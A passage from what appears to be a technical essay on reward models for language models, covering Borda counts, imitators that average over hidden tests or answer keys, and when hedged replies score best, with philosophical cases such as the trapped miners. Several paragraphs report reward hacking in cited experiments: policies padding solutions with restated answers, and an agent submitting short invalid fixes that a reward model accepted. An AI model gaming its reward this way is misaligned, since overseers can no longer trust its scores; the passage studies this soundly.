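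$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a, b).$$

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves in Theorem 3.1 that the learned scores rank outputs exactly by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can score each output independently. Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

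$$\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = BC(a).$$

So the model's average predicted win rate for each output equals the real one. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every output, so outputs with higher Borda counts always get higher scores. An output that wins every comparison would need an infinite score, but the theorem still holds if training includes a small penalty on large scores.

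For the date request, comparisons turn out to be harmless. When verdicts are only 0 or 1 and ties count one half, the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$p(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_a - m_b),$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the average verdicts. The Borda count therefore rises in a straight line with the average verdict, and the two always give the same order.

| Reply | Average verdict | Likelier verdict | Borda count |
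|---|---|---|---|
| "March 4, 2026" | 0.55 | 1 | 0.49 |
| "April 3, 2026" | 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Both readings | 0.70 | 1 | 0.57 |

The Borda count does not preserve the acceptance rate, since 0.57 measures how the reply does against these particular rivals. But its ranking can be wrong only when utilities differ in size as well as in sign.

### When comparisons recover the mean

Even with graded utilities, comparisons sometimes give the right order. Theorem 3.2 covers the case where each output's utility is its mean plus noise from the hidden data, and the noise is independent across outputs with the same distribution for each. If $a$ has a higher mean than $b$, its utility has the same distribution as that of $b$, shifted upward. It therefore beats any third output at least as often as $b$ does, and it beats $b$ more than half the time. (The last step requires a positive probability that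 the difference between two noise terms is close to zero, which is true of normal and uniform noise.) Annotators' random slips could plausibly fit these assumptions. Disagreement about what the user wanted usually doesn't, because it affects some outputs much more than others.

In general, no method can recover the order of the means from comparisons. The proof of Theorem 3.4 needs only two outputs, $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a$ is always worth 0 and $b$ is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 1. If instead $b$ is worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, its mean is −1. In both cases $b$ wins half of the comparisons. The data are identical, so any learning algorithm must produce the same ranking in both cases, which is wrong in one of them.

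The annotators here always pick the output with the higher utility. If their choices were noisy, the noise could reveal something about strength of preference, since people make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is large. Halpern and colleagues show that even noisy choices don't identify the mean across a varied population unless the probability of choosing an output rises linearly with its advantage. The accept/reject case identifies the mean because it has this linear relation.

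The learned scores can misrank outputs even when most comparisons in every pair favor the output with the higher mean. In a three-output example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, output $a$ is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, $b$ is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and $c$ is always worth 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. Output $a$ beats each of the others 60% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the learned scores put $b$ first because it beats $c$ so often.

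Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks outputs by how many others each one beats by majority vote, which is Copeland's rule. It would put $a$ first here, but it discards the size of each majority, much as the mode does for single verdicts.

The example also shows that an output's score depends on what else is in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes two types of user who disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising the share of a third response in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the first two, although no user's utilities change. Near-copies of one answer can have a similar effect, and language models tend to produce many near-copies when asked for many candidate responses.

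### An optimum just below 0.8

Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a synthetic example. The outputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden data is a fair coin toss. An output $a$ below 0.8 has utility $a$ however the coin lands. An output $a$ of 0.8 or more has utility $2a$ on heads and 0 on tails. The mean utility is therefore $a$ for every output, so the best output on average is 1.

To find the Borda count, compare $a$ with a rival $b$ drawn evenly from the whole range.

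- If $a$ is below 0.8, it beats every rival smaller than itself, which contributes $a$. The rivals from 0.8 upward make up a fifth of the range, and $a$ beats them only on tails, which contributes 0.1. The total is $a + 0.1$.
- If $a$ is 0.8 or more, then on heads it beats every smaller rival, so its win rate is $a$. On tails it loses to all the rivals below 0.8 and ties with the rest, so its win rate is 0.1. The average is $(a + 0.1)/2$.

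The Borda count rises towards 0.9 as $a$ approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45, and reaches only 0.55 at $a = 1$. The learned optimum is therefore just below $a = 0.8$, where the mean utility is about 0.8 instead of 1. The best output, $a = 1$, gets the same score as $a = 0.45$, which has less than half its mean utility. A neural network trained on such comparisons closely followed the Borda count. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described the network's learned utility as peaking right before the noisy region.

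The model ranks a certain 0.8 above an even chance of 2 or nothing, as a cautious investor might, but the investor would take the gamble if the prize were large enough. If the outputs from 0.8 upward were worth $200a$ on heads, the mean would rise to $100a$ and the Borda count wouldn't change.

The Borda count is itself an average of ranks. For each value of the hidden data, we can convert the utility of $a$ into the share of outputs it beats, counting ties as one half. This share is 1 whenever $a$ beats every output, regardless of the margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the average of these shares over the hidden data is the Borda count.

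### The Pell Grant

The same insensitivity to size can harm people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most students get a slightly better answer, but the poorer ones may lose information they needed to work out how to afford college.

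Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and each loses 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning it raises utility by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units on average, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons. An imitator trained with squared error on these utilities would favor mentioning the grant.

Squared error alone wouldn't be enough, though, because an average can reflect a large stake only if the verdicts record it. If each student gave only a thumbs up or down, the average verdict would be 0.2 for the response that mentions the grant and perhaps 0.8 for the one that doesn't. A chatbot trained on perfect predictions of these averages would learn the same thing as it did from the comparisons.

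### Choosing an average

The case for the mean is strongest when utilities are on a common scale and the aim is the greatest total benefit. Shirali and colleagues add that a person's choices determine their utilities only up to an added constant. Under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine people's utilities for an output into one score without making the ranking depend on those constants. They also object that the Borda count can favor mediocre outputs. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest mean utility and the highest Borda count, though only by a small margin.

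Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility can be lost by choosing the Borda winner. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between outputs with Bradley-Terry probabilities, computed after multiplying the utilities by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means more decisive choices. For large $\beta$, there are populations in which the best output has an average utility about $\beta$ times that of the Borda winner. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor better than about $\beta/2$, so some of this loss is unavoidable. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical reward model loses.

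Training on comparisons can favor a strategy that is worse on average even when people don't disagree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a single labeler who never makes a mistake and a model that can't tell certain queries apart. The model has to choose one strategy for all of them, but the labeler reveals only which strategy is better on each query, not by how much. A strategy that is slightly worse on most of the queries and far better on a few can then lose. The paper concludes that training on open-ended work needs human scores, not just more comparisons.

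If one marker's 7 is another's 5, the mean score mixes the quality of the work with the habits of the markers. Doubling every rating one person gives would double their influence on the mean but leave a Borda count unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits those people's influence and favors outputs that are broadly acceptable. But annotators can sometimes manipulate the count to help their favorite, by ranking its closest rival lower than they think it deserves.

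The median is useful when a few verdicts may be wildly wrong, because it changes little or not at all if a marker types 100 instead of 10. The mode suits a final decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, such as whether to send an answer to the user. The developer can derive that decision from a calibrated probability, but can't recover the probability from the decision.

The choice is easier for answer keys and test suites, because a pass counts the same whichever answer or tests were hidden. There are no personal scales to reconcile, and the average verdict is the chance of passing.

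## Policies that know no more than the imitator

A policy that can't see the hidden note can't tailor its replies to it, so the grader accepts any reply it writes as often, on average, as an ideal imitator predicts. Training such a policy on the averaged reward therefore optimizes the same objective as training it on the grader's verdicts.

### Why the two rewards agree

A blind policy's output is independent of $z$ given $x$. It produces the output $y$ with the same probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ whatever the hidden data is. Let the imitator predict the average verdict over the hidden data for the task, $f(x, y) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, g(x, y, z)$. On one task, the policy's expected true verdict is

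$$\sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, g(x, y, z) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, g(x, y, z) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, f(x, y).$$

The left side sums the policy's chances of passing over the notes, and the right side sums the imitator's predictions over the outputs. Averaging over tasks gives $\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[f]$, a case of the law of total expectation. The left side can use $\pi(y \mid x)$ because the policy is blind. An informed policy would require $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ instead, and the last step of the proof would fail.

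Suppose a policy answers the date request with "March 4, 2026" 50% of the time, "April 3, 2026" 30% of the time and both readings 20% of the time. Under the four possible notes, in the order of the earlier table, it passes with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the notes, is 0.55. The imitator's predictions give the same number, since 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.55.

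The equality holds for every blind policy, so the two rewards rank blind policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Under either reward, the best blind policy always gives the output with the highest $f(x, y)$. For the date request, that is the reply with both readings, which passes 70% of the time.

On average, a basic policy-gradient algorithm moves the policy in the direction $\mathbb{E}[r\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. By the same argument, replacing $g$ with $f$ leaves this direction unchanged. Many current algorithms also divide the rewards in each group of outputs by their standard deviation. This differs between $g$ and $f$, so the two rewards may weight tasks differently during training.

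### Who wrote the training outputs

The imitator has to learn the average over $P(z \mid x)$, which it will do only if the outputs in its training data were also written without access to $z$. Suppose that people who knew which date each user meant wrote the single-date replies. The grader would have accepted all of them, so the imitator would predict 1 for both "March 4, 2026" and "April 3, 2026". A policy without access to $z$ trained on those predictions would give a single date and pass at most 55% of the time. The safest training data is therefore outputs sampled from models that have no access to $z$. These outputs also have to include the kinds of reply that the policy might learn to produce, because the data doesn't constrain the imitator's predictions for kinds of reply that never occur in it.

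Training against the true grader can also teach a policy about the hidden data. In a fixed set of training tasks, each task usually comes with one answer key or one set of tests. If the policy sees a task often enough, it can learn from the verdicts alone that, for example, a particular bug report needs a function called `get_annotation`. It still doesn't know the hidden data for new tasks, so the equality is best read as a statement about those.

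### Less noise

The averaged reward has an advantage over the grader's own verdicts, because it leaves out the part of the verdict that a blind policy can't influence. Let $s$ be any one component of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(g\,s) = \operatorname{Var}(f\,s) + \mathbb{E}[\,s^2 \operatorname{Var}(g \mid x, y)\,].$$

The last term contains the variance that no imitator can predict. This variance raised the imitator's loss, but in the policy's training it is noise, and the imitator removes it.

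In the date example this noise is large. On a single request, the grader prefers the reply with both readings to "March 4, 2026" with probability 0.315, prefers the reverse with probability 0.165, and otherwise gives both the same verdict. The average difference is 0.15 and its standard deviation is 0.68, so it takes about 80 requests before the average difference is twice its standard error. The ideal imitator gives the two replies 0.70 and 0.55 every time. Someone had to collect enough verdicts to estimate those averages, but the policy's training can then reuse the averages at every step.

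In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest that noise of this kind matters in practice. They trained coding agents on scores for the first 40 steps of each attempt and compared this with training on test results for full attempts. The agents trained on early scores did slightly better, solving 51.6% of held-out tasks against 49.7%, even though the scores and the test results ranked only 60.9% of pairs the same way, among pairs of attempts with different test results. One of their explanations is that a test result depends partly on events after step 40, which add noise to anything learned about the first 40 steps. Another is that the tests often gave every attempt in a group the same reward, which made 34.3% of the groups useless for training. The experiment doesn't test the equality, because a stronger model wrote the scoring criteria with access to the test results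 of earlier attempts at the same tasks.

### Hedging would appear under the grader too

If the developer replaces the imitator with a grader that reads the actual note for every training reply, a policy that can't see the note still scores best by giving both readings. The policy hedges because it lacks information about what the user meant, so a more accurate reward model won't remove the hedging. The developer could give the policy that information, let it ask the user which order they meant, or change how the grader treats hedged replies, which determines how often hedging scores best.

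### Is the averaging harmless?

Most policies have never seen the answer key or the tests. When such a policy is trained with an ideal imitator, the developer loses nothing by averaging, because the policy learns the same behavior as it would from the grader's own verdicts, and with less noise. This conclusion doesn't extend to decisions about single cases, to policies that know some of the hidden data, or to imperfect imitators.

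A reward of 0.70 equals the average verdict, but no single reply receives that verdict. This error matters once the developer uses the reward to choose among finished outputs. Suppose the policy writes all three replies to each date request and the developer sends only one. With the grader's verdicts, the developer can always find an acceptable reply, because one of the single dates is always right. With the imitator's predictions, the developer always sends the reply that gives both readings, which succeeds in 70% of cases. The equality doesn't apply when the developer uses the grader's verdicts, because those verdicts depend on the note and the policy and grader together are therefore no longer blind.

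Yao and colleagues measured this gap for software repair. They sampled eight attempts per task from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model. Picking one attempt at random solved 58.6% of the tasks, picking with the reward model of Shum and colleagues solved 61.6%, and picking with the hidden tests would have solved 76.2%. Part of the reward model's shortfall against the hidden tests is due to error rather than missing information, because it was trained on other models' attempts.

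Selection results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the selector was given. *SWE-World* raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2% by picking the best of eight attempts, while two earlier reward models that score only the attempt reached 59.4% and 59.6%. But the selector's input, as the paper defines it, includes the hidden tests, which a developer facing a new bug would not have.

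For an informed policy the equality fails outright, because its outputs vary with the very data that the imitator averages over.

An imperfect imitator can cause problems even when the policy is blind. If the imitator is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any output, the policy that maximizes its predictions has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$, because the imitator can overrate the chosen output by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$. In the date example the two best replies are 0.15 apart, so errors below 0.075 can't change the choice. But $\varepsilon$ has to cover everything the policy could write. Developers can measure only the average error on outputs they already have, while training steers the policy towards outputs that the imitator overrates. Yao and colleagues make a related point about updates, that including more groups in a batch shrinks independent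 errors but not errors that push in the same direction every time.

### Maths without the reference answer

A direct test of the equality would be to train two copies of the same blind policy on tasks that leave $z$ uncertain, one rewarded by the grader and the other by an imitator trained on that grader's verdicts. The grader would then judge both policies.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The rewards came from language models that saw either only the problem and the solution or the reference answer as well. One pair of these reward models had been trained further on about 19,000 labeled solutions sampled from the policy. Before training, the policy averaged 35.20% on five sets of competition problems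 and 15.57% on a physics benchmark.

| Reward model | Maths, no reference | Maths, with reference | Physics, no reference | Physics, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.84 | 40.70 | 17.84 | 16.93 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.88 | 41.16 | 16.48 | 18.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 43.41 | 43.24 | 18.75 | 19.36 |

Giving the trained reward models the reference answer made almost no difference to the policy's performance on maths, although the reference did make the prompted 32B model's verdicts 16 percentage points more accurate. Access to the reference didn't guarantee a useful reward. A rule-based checker had the reference but often failed to recognize equivalent expressions, and the policy trained with it ended at 35.67%, about where it started.

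This result is consistent with the equality but isn't a strict test of it. A maths problem contains enough information to determine its answer, so where the reference-free model couldn't work out some verdicts, it lacked ability rather than information. Aggarwal and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching each label exactly, which favors predicting the likelier verdict over the average.

The source of the training data mattered more than the reference. When the reference-free reward model learned from solutions by Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B instead of the policy's own, the policy reached only 41.08% and 40.41%, respectively, slightly worse than with the prompted model. An ideal imitator would give the right average for any output its data covered, but a limited one seems to do best on outputs like those it learned from.

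Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, replaced an answer checker partway through training. Their algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the problem and the solution so far. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the ideal critic predicts the conditional expectation of the verdict. The critic is an imitator because it never sees the reference answer. They froze it after it had learned from 563,200 checked solutions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 300 more steps against either the checker or the frozen critic.

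The policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.8% with the checker and to 41.1% with the critic. These results are close, but there was little room for a difference to show, and each figure comes from a single checkpoint. Li and colleagues also corrected the critic's score for the length of the solution and then converted it to 1 or 0 with a threshold, so the critic's policy didn't train on the averaged reward itself.

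There was good reason to threshold the score, because policies exploited it otherwise. With the length correction but no threshold, one policy peaked at 29.2% on AIME 2026, above the best score of 25.0% for training with the checker. It then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point, as it learned to write longer solutions that restated their answers dozens of times. In an earlier run with neither correction nor threshold, solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. An ideal imitator's score would have been safe to use directly, so these failures come from errors in the critic. Even the thresholded reward slowly began to accept too many solutions, and by step 300 its acceptance rate was about 5 percentage points higher than the checker's.

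### Hidden tests for code

Software repair is a better setting for the comparison because the bug report often doesn't fully determine the tests. Shum and colleagues' reward model receives the full record of an attempt and the resulting code change, but not the tests. They used its rewards to train a coding agent with 30 billion parameters, and compared this with training on rewards from the hidden tests, on the sum of the two rewards, and on rewards from a poorly calibrated model trained on only 5,000 attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks after training.

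| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Reward model | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The first two rows are nearly equal. Of the experiments here, they come closest to showing that the equality holds when the data is really hidden, but the comparison has confounds. The reward model had learned from about 100,000 labeled attempts, which the agent trained on tests alone did not benefit from. Some of those attempts came from the same collections as the agent's training tasks, so the reward model may have learned something about the particular tests.

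Training with the combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, against 51.8% with the tests alone. With an ideal imitator, the expected sum of the two rewards is exactly twice the average verdict, apart from a small penalty for unfinished attempts. Adding the imitator therefore wouldn't change which blind policy is best, and any benefit would have to come from faster or less noisy learning. Using the reward model alone would be less noisy still. Shum and colleagues found that this produced faster progress at first but weaker results later, which they attribute to inaccurate scores.

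### Reward models that see the hidden data

Some similar-looking experiments replace an expensive grader with a cheaper one that sees the same information. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Up to twelve language models supplied the rewards, and three frontier models graded the resulting policies. Both sets of graders saw the rubric, so neither set averaged over hidden criteria.

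Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was good enough in the sense of the title. Policies trained with it scored on average 0.010 below those trained with the best grader available in each setting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. But Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with a frontier grader because that would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that several imperfect graders can work about equally well, but it doesn't test whether any of them matches the reference graders as a source of reward.

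The reward model in *SWE-World* receives the original fix as well as the tests, but its larger version still gets only 77% of verdicts right. Nothing is hidden from it, so more computation could in principle remove all of its errors, but not all of an imitator's. Training against the smaller version raised an agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the reward model gave its verdict without reasoning first, it accepted short, invalid fixes despite having $z$, and the agent soon learned to submit them.

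### Differences within one task

Shum and colleagues' two early reward models could pick attempts equally well and still differ in training, because picking depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses every attempt's score. The researchers argue that a reward model for training also needs good calibration and a high AUC, and they give a short proof that a calibrated reward makes updates unbiased.

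The proof requires a stronger assumption than calibration. A score that always equals the overall average verdict is calibrated, but it rewards every output equally. In the date example, the expected update would then be zero, while the true grader's update moves the policy towards giving both readings. The two updates are guaranteed to agree if the score equals the average verdict for each individual output, as the equality assumes.

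A high AUC can mislead for the same reason. Training compares outputs for the same task, but an imitator can get a high AUC just by recognizing which tasks are easy. When Li and colleagues' critic had read only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each solution, its AUC was 0.958 over all problems but 0.526 among attempts at the same problem, where chance would give 0.5. With up to 5,120 tokens visible, the overall AUC rose only to 0.979, while the AUC within problems rose to 0.843. Shum and colleagues pool attempts at different tasks in both the AUC and the calibration error they report, so neither measure isolates the differences within a task that the policy learns from.

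Some miscalibration is harmless. Adding the same amount to every score on a task has no effect once the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The imitator trained on too many rejected date replies would still lead a blind policy to the right reply, because its scores rank the replies in the correct order.

Measuring a reward by its agreement with a reference grader has the same weakness. Plesner and colleagues summarize agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's "criterion met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader finds. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76, but training against one produced some of the best policies, while training against the other produced policies worse than the untrained model. The F1 score counts every criterion equally and pools all the questions, whereas the policy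 learns from differences in weighted score between answers to the same question.

In an even sharper case from Aggarwal and colleagues, a small model that compared answers with the reference agreed with human judgments on 83% of a set of difficult cases, and a larger model agreed on 95%. Training with the larger model raised a policy's average score across their benchmarks from 13.31% to 31.80%, but training with the smaller one lowered it to 9.54%.

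## Hedged outputs that are best on average and sometimes rejected

For the date request, a blind policy does best by giving both readings, which passes 70% of the time, compared with 55% for "March 4, 2026". In the 30% of requests where giving both readings fails, the right single date would always have passed. That date is March 4 in 16.5% of all requests and April 3 in 13.5%. Anyone who can read the note can therefore identify a better reply in those cases.

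For any given note, the hedged reply does no better than the right single date. Its advantage is that the policy can give it without information about which date is right.

### When hedging wins

Suppose a task has $k$ possible readings with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and a committed output passes only if its reading is the right one. Let $q$ be the probability that the grader accepts the hedged output, averaged over the hidden data. An ideal imitator predicts $p_i$ for the committed outputs and $q$ for the hedged one, so hedging wins when

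$$q > \max_i p_i.$$

If the $k$ readings are equally likely, the condition is $q > 1/k$. With two readings, the grader must accept hedged outputs more than half the time, but with ten, it only needs to accept them more than 10% of the time. The threshold can't be lower than $1/k$, because the most likely reading always has a probability of at least $1/k$.

Clues about the hidden data raise the threshold for hedging. In the earlier case, 90% of users with British spelling meant the day first, and 85% of the others meant the month first. If the chance that the note allows both readings is still 0.7 in each group, a policy that notices the spelling should give each user a single date based on it. That policy would pass 87% of the time, so it would stop hedging even with the same grader.

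A hedged output can also cover only some of the readings. In research on classifiers that can return several labels, a set of $s$ labels earns a credit $c(s)$ if it includes the true label and 0 otherwise. The 2019 paper *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* lists several common choices for $c(s)$. The table applies three of them to the date request, where "March 4, 2026" alone has an expected score of 0.55.

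| Credit for a set of $s$ answers | Expected score for both dates | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recall) | 1.00 | Both readings |
| $2/(1 + s)$ (F1) | 0.67 | Both readings |
| $1/s$ (precision) | 0.50 | "March 4, 2026" |

If a set of $s$ answers earns $1/s$ when it contains the correct one, its expected score is the average probability of its answers, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer. Under this rule, hedging is therefore never strictly better than giving the most likely answer alone. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives $1/s$ as the least that such a set should earn, because with any less, picking one of its answers at random would score higher on average.

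### When the same average favors guessing

If the grader never accepts a hedged output, $q$ is 0 and the best output is the most likely committed one, however unlikely it is. With ten equally likely readings, the policy learns to pick one and state it plainly, and it fails 90% of the time. Averaging over the hidden data therefore makes a policy cautious only if the grader gives hedged outputs enough credit.

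*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a general version of this. It considers binary graders, which score every response 0 or 1, accept at least one response, and always give 0 to abstentions such as "I don't know". Abstaining is never optimal, whatever probabilities the model assigns to these graders, because an abstention always scores 0 and at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1. The paper's definition of an error excludes ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from someone who meant land lines. But the proof holds for any source of uncertainty about the grader, including hidden notes.

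Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use this kind of grading, including SWE-bench. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring models by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

A small change in the grader's instructions can decide whether a hedged answer gets credit. The original grading prompt for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, permits hedging as long as the response includes the whole reference answer and nothing incorrect or contradictory (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tightened this rule, so that a response listing several candidates counts as not attempted unless it settles on one as the likeliest. The stricter rule makes sense for their benchmark, because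 they wanted to stop models from gaining by listing guesses and they also removed clearly ambiguous questions. Applied to the date request, it would make "March 4, 2026" the most accurate reply.

How much an unattempted question costs depends on the metric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that guessing is optimal for plain accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards holding back. In the results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Opus 4 only 35.5%, so their overall accuracy was 50.9% and 19.2%. (Opus 4 may have attempted the easier questions, so the equal rates don't mean that the two models knew equally much.)

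Current models often guess when a question leaves something out. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the main referent from 142 factual questions, and five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined only about a third of the time. Of the answers they gave, 5.7% mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer. Graders that give no credit for hedging would encourage such guessing, but the study doesn't trace the behavior to any particular reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence, since changing the reward for "I don't know" changed how often trained models gave wrong answers.

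### Ten miners and three drugs

With accept/reject verdicts, any output that might pass is among the best in the cases where it passes. But with graded verdicts, an output can have the highest average even though it is known in advance not to be the best in any case. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, took the standard philosophical example of this from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan.

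Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten drown if they block the wrong one, and one drowns if they block neither, because the water splits between the shafts. The table gives the number saved in each case, and the average if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

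| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft is the hedge. The rescuers know that one of the other actions would save one more miner, but most people agree that they should still block neither. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is $p$, blocking A saves $10p$ miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only when $p$ is above 0.9.

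*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes Frank Jackson's version, in which a doctor named Jill is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

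Both cases depend on how good or bad the outcomes are, as well as on their order. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that facts about which action would be best provide only a ranking, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. A driver who speeds through a blind intersection will probably get home sooner and meet nobody. Whether speeding is reasonable depends on whether the unlikely hazard is another car or a puddle.

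An imitator can lose this information during training. Suppose annotators know where the miners are and compare the actions in pairs. Blocking neither shaft beats blocking the wrong one and loses to blocking the right one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, each action wins half of its comparisons, so all three have the same Borda count. If the miners are in shaft A with probability 0.55, the counts are 0.53 for blocking A, 0.50 for blocking neither and 0.47 for blocking B. A policy trained on these scores would block shaft A, which drowns all ten miners 45% of the time.

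An accept/reject grader that passes only a complete rescue would be no better. It would always give 0 to blocking neither shaft, so the policy would learn to guess which shaft to block. This hedge scores best on average if the verdict is the number of miners saved, or if the grader accepts any rescue that saves at least nine.

### Is a rejected hedge a mistake?

When the grader rejects the reply with both readings, whether the policy made a mistake depends on what the rescuers ought to do, which is disputed.

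Objectivists hold that people ought to do whatever would be best in light of all the facts. On this view, the rescuers know that blocking neither shaft is wrong. G. E. Moore defended objectivism by noting that people can be justified in claiming they ought to do something if it is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this doesn't help here, because blocking neither shaft is certainly not best. According to Mason, Fred Feldman accepts the uncomfortable conclusion and insists that, in a case like Jackson's, the right act is still the one that would turn out best. Mason rejects objectivism but concedes that the example alone doesn't refute Feldman.

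The opposing view is that what people ought to do depends on their evidence. Mason defends a version based on the beliefs, probabilities and values that a reasonable person would have in the agent's position. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, argues that learning the facts afterwards doesn't change the judgement. Rescuers who block shaft A and then find that the miners were in it took an irresponsible risk and deserve blame, even though everyone survived. Saving all ten would have been best, he says, but that doesn't mean the rescuers ought to have tried.

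The main difficulty for the evidence-based view is advice. Suppose the rescuers say that they ought to block neither shaft, and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, even though the rescuers have judged their own evidence correctly. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that neither view works as it stands. They propose that the truth of an "ought" claim varies with a body of information, and to make this consistent they give up the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q".

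Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the objective "ought" doesn't always take priority, even when people know what it recommends. Wherever the miners are, the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft that contains them, so they objectively ought to block a shaft. The rescuers know this, but they still shouldn't block one. In *Should you rescue the miners?*, Schwarz adds that people can't be obliged to do something they have no idea how to do. For example, someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe has no duty to open it, even if opening it would prevent a tragedy.

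For an objectivist, the reply with both readings is a mistake in the 30% of cases where the grader rejects it, and a hedge like blocking neither shaft is always a mistake. On the evidence-based view, a blind policy makes no mistake by giving both readings, but replying "March 4, 2026" is a mistake even in the 55% of cases where it passes. Regret fits the evidence-based view because it compares a policy with the best policy that has the same knowledge. Whatever the note contains, the hedged reply has a regret of 0 and "March 4, 2026" has a regret of 0.15.

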